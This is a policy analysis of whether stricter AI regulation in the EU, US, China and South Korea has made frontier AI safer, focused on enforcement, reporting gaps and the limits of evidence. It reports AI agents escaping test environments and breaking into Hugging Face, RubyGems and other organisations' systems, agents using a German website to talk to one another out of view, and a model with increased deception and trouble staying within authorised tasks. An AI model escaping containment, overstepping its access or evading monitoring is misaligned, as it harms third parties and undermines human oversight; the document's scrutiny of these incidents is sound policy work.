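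The argument that governments are competing to loosen their rules is stronger for rules on AI in hiring, credit and similar areas. Colorado postponed its law, Canada's bill died, Brazil's bill lost some of its high-risk provisions, and South Korea promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Each government had its own reasons, but industry complained about cost in several of these places, and each delay makes later ones easier to defend.

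Rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models have instead become stricter. Bullock attributes the change in Washington largely to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in April 2026. In June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public temporarily. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. Evidence of danger can apparently outweigh governments' fear of losing business, at least for the few models that frighten them.

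December 2027 will be a better test of the EU's motives. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, it can no longer plausibly blame missing standards.

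## Have stricter regional rules made AI safer?

Strict rules could spread around the world without driving any developer away and still leave AI as dangerous as before. Supporters who claim that a rule made AI safer have to show that it changed what companies do, that the new practice changed how they test, secure or release models, and that less harm followed. At each step, they have to compare the result with what the companies would have done anyway, because most frontier developers tested for dangerous capabilities before any law required it.

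| Step | What would show it | Evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule changes company practice | Companies do something new and give the rule as their reason | Good for labels and documents, moderate for risk management |
| The practice changes testing, security or releases | A developer fixes a weakness or holds back a model because of it | Weak: a few suggestive cases, all with other possible explanations |
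| The change lowers harm | Fewer or milder incidents than without the rule | None yet |

The clearest changes in practice concern transparency. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reports that Anthropic announced that text from future Claude models would carry a watermark to comply with the AI Act, and that OpenAI said it was publishing training data summaries and embedding signals that show where content came from. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content by the end of July 2026. These measures may reduce deception, but they do very little about weapons or loss of control.

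The European Commission says that from August 2025 the AI Office held technical talks with developers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The talks are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they led any company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

### The first test of the AI Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. The incidents were small examples of the loss of control that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties are meant to prevent, and they came to light just before the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties.

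The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Supervision before that date was very cooperative, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

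According to Euractiv, the Office asked some 30 companies about copyright and a smaller group about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients of these requests in the United States, Europe and Asia, a total that can make the safety inquiry look larger than it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Office was asking, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a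 test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

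Four months of enforcement have produced questions but no announced fine or restriction. That is slow compared with the pace of AI development, but normal for the Commission. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened several cases within months of starting to enforce its content rules for large platforms in 2023, but none of them led to a fine in the first year. The procedural rules for evaluating AI models and imposing fines came into force only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

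### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. On the reading most favourable to the companies, the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, because they happened during internal tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the duties for models with systemic risk begin once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

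*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the agents involved in the breach as built on two models, the unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship product. The exemption is a much weaker defence for Sol's part in it, at least if Sol was already on sale in Europe.

Another argument is that using a system in-house can count as putting it into service. A legal memorandum summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that the Act could apply once a company releases a system internally, or once its staff in the EU use output that the system produces abroad. Big American developers have European offices, so the Act could cover a good deal of their internal use. But the argument is strongest for AI systems, whereas the Act's duties on catastrophic risk apply to models.

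The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty".

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves a controlled environment. His view makes sense as policy, but the Act's definition of real-world testing doesn't fit this case well. It describes a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test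 a model on Hugging Face.

The Commission may be able to avoid some of these questions. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would fit with the duty to notify the Commission of a powerful model while it is still in development, which shows that the Act covers part of the period before launch. Lawyers have questioned whether the duty to assess risks applies that early.

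The answer matters beyond these two companies. If the exemption is broad, the most capable models would stay outside the Act for as long as their developers kept them in-house. A narrow exemption would bring much ordinary research under EU law, including work in California on models that may never be sold in Europe. Lagodinsky thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the broad reading prevailed. Even the Digital Omnibus, which mostly postponed duties, took eight months from proposal to entry into force, long enough for a developer to release more than one generation of models.

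### What companies have to report

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) finds that the Act required this report but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

The Code of Practice ties the duty to report to harm. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. No deadline clearly applies if a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm, even though regulators most need to know about near misses of this kind.

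A later case shows how much the rules leave to the developer. OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum for talking to one another. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office of this, while The Next Web cites the Commission as saying that OpenAI had filed a report. The accounts may differ because they date from different weeks.

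There is no such conflict over the other case. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

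California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. An agent that enters another company's servers and hurts nobody may fit neither category. Arnold and Llerena see the Hugging Face breach as evidence that the United States needs stronger information-sharing requirements.

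European officials also disagree about how well the arrangements worked. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both statements can be true, because companies can report to the Commission confidentially without telling Parliament.

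### Safety decisions that no law ordered

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal.

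No known legal order required this, and the Code of Practice lets developers set most of their own criteria for acceptable risk. American government testing is unlikely to explain it, because the June order's threshold is about hacking ability and Jain's is about alignment. SB 53 may have mattered slightly more, since it makes a developer's own safety framework binding, but its maximum penalty is trivial compared with the revenue from a flagship model.

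Company policy is therefore the best explanation, though the company was under unusual pressure. The AI Office had sent its first questions a month earlier. Current and former employees of AI companies had publicly raised safety concerns, and the heads of the leading developers had agreed in mid-September to do more, according to Euractiv. OpenAI's president signed the White House accord the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't separate the effect of expected regulation from that of embarrassment over the summer's incidents.

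Developers have also held back models when no law required it. In 2019, several years before any law on frontier models, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities, although no law prevented a general release. This history suggests that the AI Act is not responsible for every cautious decision since August 2025.

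A company can weaken a voluntary standard if its commitment fades. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A law that bound all developers would remove that excuse. The commercial cost in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra was modest because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Company policy would be harder to uphold if it meant giving up a year of sales.

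The year's most forceful government intervention came from the United States, which has no general AI law. In June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). The order shows that a government can stop a model without such a law, but it is poor evidence about the effect of strict safety rules because officials were concerned about foreigners' access to the models.

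### Which governments saw the strongest models first

Governments can check a developer's claims only if they can test its models. How early a government got access in 2026 had little to do with how strict its laws were. American agencies have had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Britain, which has no frontier AI law either, published tests of Mythos's hacking abilities within days of Anthropic announcing the model in April.

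EU bodies had to wait for access to AI models. In May the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and said it would like something similar from Anthropic, Agence Europe (2026) reported. By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet discussed access, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP).

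At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for testing Mythos before a wider release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA was the first EU agency to be offered access, but its job is to help defend European networks. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, was still struggling to get access to Mythos and some other frontier models as its powers took effect, The Next Web reported.

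The EU got access late, and the body that most needed it was among the last to get it. Relations with the developer and technical skill seem to have mattered more than legal authority. This may change, because a developer that refuses the AI Office access for an evaluation now risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said in the spring that it would use the powers it would gain in August to obtain access to Mythos if necessary. It could still face a dispute over whether a model that only a few partners can use is on the European market.

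Early access lets a government warn banks and hospitals about a model's new hacking ability, but it doesn't by itself make the model safer, because the developer can still release it unchanged. To show that access improved safety, a government would have to publish cases in which its testers found a problem and the developer fixed it before launch. American and British testers have occasionally described such fixes, for example when they helped OpenAI find weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent in 2025. The results of the classified American tests will probably stay secret.

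### What China tests for

China's compulsory checks before launch mostly concern content, so they provide weaker evidence that strict rules work than might be expected. The 2024 technical document behind them lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medicine.

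Besides the main question bank, companies need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The 5 per cent limit keeps companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything political. These standards are more precise than anything in the AI Act, but a model could meet them all and still give expert help to someone building a biological weapon, if the questions didn't cover it.

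China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee revised in September 2025, covers the risks of loss of control and misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance and doesn't set a test that a model must pass before launch.

Comparisons of American and Chinese models give mixed results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

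The testers work for a government that wants American models to win, and they tested only one Chinese company, so the figures may not represent the whole industry. But if the gap is real, it is evidence against a simple link between strict law and safe models, because the less secure model came from a country with compulsory checks and the more secure ones came from a country that had no binding frontier AI law in force. The checks evidently don't replace safety work on the dangers they leave out.

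The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 compared companies' practices instead of testing their models. Among American companies, its expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Among Chinese companies, it gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D and Alibaba a D−. Grades varied about as much among the American companies as between the two countries, although the American companies faced much the same rules. Companies earn credit for publishing information, so the index may undervalue work that Chinese companies do without announcing it.

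Both comparisons are about a year old and include no models from 2026. They also can't show whether European rules produce safer developers, because neither covers Mistral. Even if they did, a difference between Mistral, OpenAI and Google would be weak evidence of the law's effect, because all three have to follow the AI Act when they sell in Europe.

### South Korea's first year

Companies have faced no risk of fines in the first year of South Korea's AI Basic Act because of a grace period. That year can therefore show what the law achieves through guidance and expectations, but not whether its small fines would deter companies.

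South Korea's privacy law has a longer record than the newer AI statutes. In February 2025 the country's data protection authority got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app. It later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts to a Chinese cloud company. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, revised its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores in late April. The company changed a specific practice within about ten weeks of the regulator stepping in, which is better evidence than anything the AI statutes have yet produced. However, the harm was loss of privacy, which the authority could identify without measuring the model's capabilities.

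### What limits enforcement

The AI Office's unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 people when its powers took effect, The Next Web reports. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). About 12 developers have probably trained a model above the Act's computing threshold, which leaves

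36 ÷ 12 = 3 people per developer

to review risk assessments, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations. The Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026), which would double the ratio if all of them joined the unit. The Belgian and Swiss group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, Lawfare notes.

Another problem is that few people can evaluate a frontier model, and developers pay them far better than a public body can. The Commission has tried to compensate with a panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)), and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. It also plans to fund more evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, but this is not due to be ready until 2027 (Virkkunen's *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

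With so few staff, the Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. A developer works out for itself whether its training run crossed the threshold, runs most of the tests, and writes up the results. Uuk reports that in November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify these claims. They pointed out in their letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

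Secrecy makes outside checks even harder. Some of it is justified, because publishing how a model helps with a weapon or a cyberattack could help an attacker. Other secrets are commercial. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This suggests that outsiders with access to internal data can correct a company's account, and that a regulator without that access might not notice the error.

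Some enforcement powers may also work poorly on models that are freely available online. The Act lets the AI Office require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell was wrong to tell MLex that the Office can't restrict a model's sale in Europe, but he is right that such an order achieves little once anyone can download the model. If the Office found a serious danger in an open model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, it could fine the company, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people had downloaded.

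A developer can immediately shut down a model that it uses only in-house, but regulators may not know that the model exists. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use to address this problem, but companies write the summaries themselves.

### Evidence that would not otherwise exist

Defenders of disclosure rules reply that it is unfair to demand proof that these laws have reduced harm, because the laws are meant first to produce the evidence needed to judge that. Tech Policy Press makes this argument about the AI Act. The Act requires developers to test their models, document the results in a form that regulators and other companies can audit, and report what goes wrong. A regulator can then compare the reported incidents with the developer's earlier assessment and see which tests failed to predict them.

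Evidence on whether stricter rules have made AI safer was scarce until recently. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026. Unlike journalists, the European Commission can now require OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose truthfully how many incidents they have had.

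A reporting duty is useful even when a company doesn't comply. Because the duty existed, a regulator had to publicly address OpenAI's silence about RubyGems, which would otherwise have been an ordinary business decision. Within days, OpenAI had announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The company was also under pressure from the press, so the change can't be credited to the duty alone. Whistleblower channels add another check, since an employee who knows a report is incomplete can now tell the AI Office securely.

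The reply is more a reason to wait for results than to be confident that the Act will improve safety. Disclosure improves safety only if someone uses the information to make a developer change something, and Lawfare warns that the Act could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety. The Commission's handling of the two investigations will be the first good indication of whether disclosure leads to changes or only to paperwork.

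Better reporting will also make the incident record harder to interpret. Suppose developers have 20 incidents a year and report a fifth of them, so the public count is 4. A new rule then cuts the true number to 15 and raises the share reported to three fifths. The public count rises to 9, and the rule seems to have made AI more dangerous even though it prevented a quarter of the incidents.

A fairer measure would be the share of incidents that a developer reports before an outsider reveals them, although it would miss the incidents that never come to light. The record for 2026 is uneven. Anthropic disclosed its three cases itself. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI said publicly that the agent was its own. The RubyGems case stayed out of public view for four months, until independent researchers found it.
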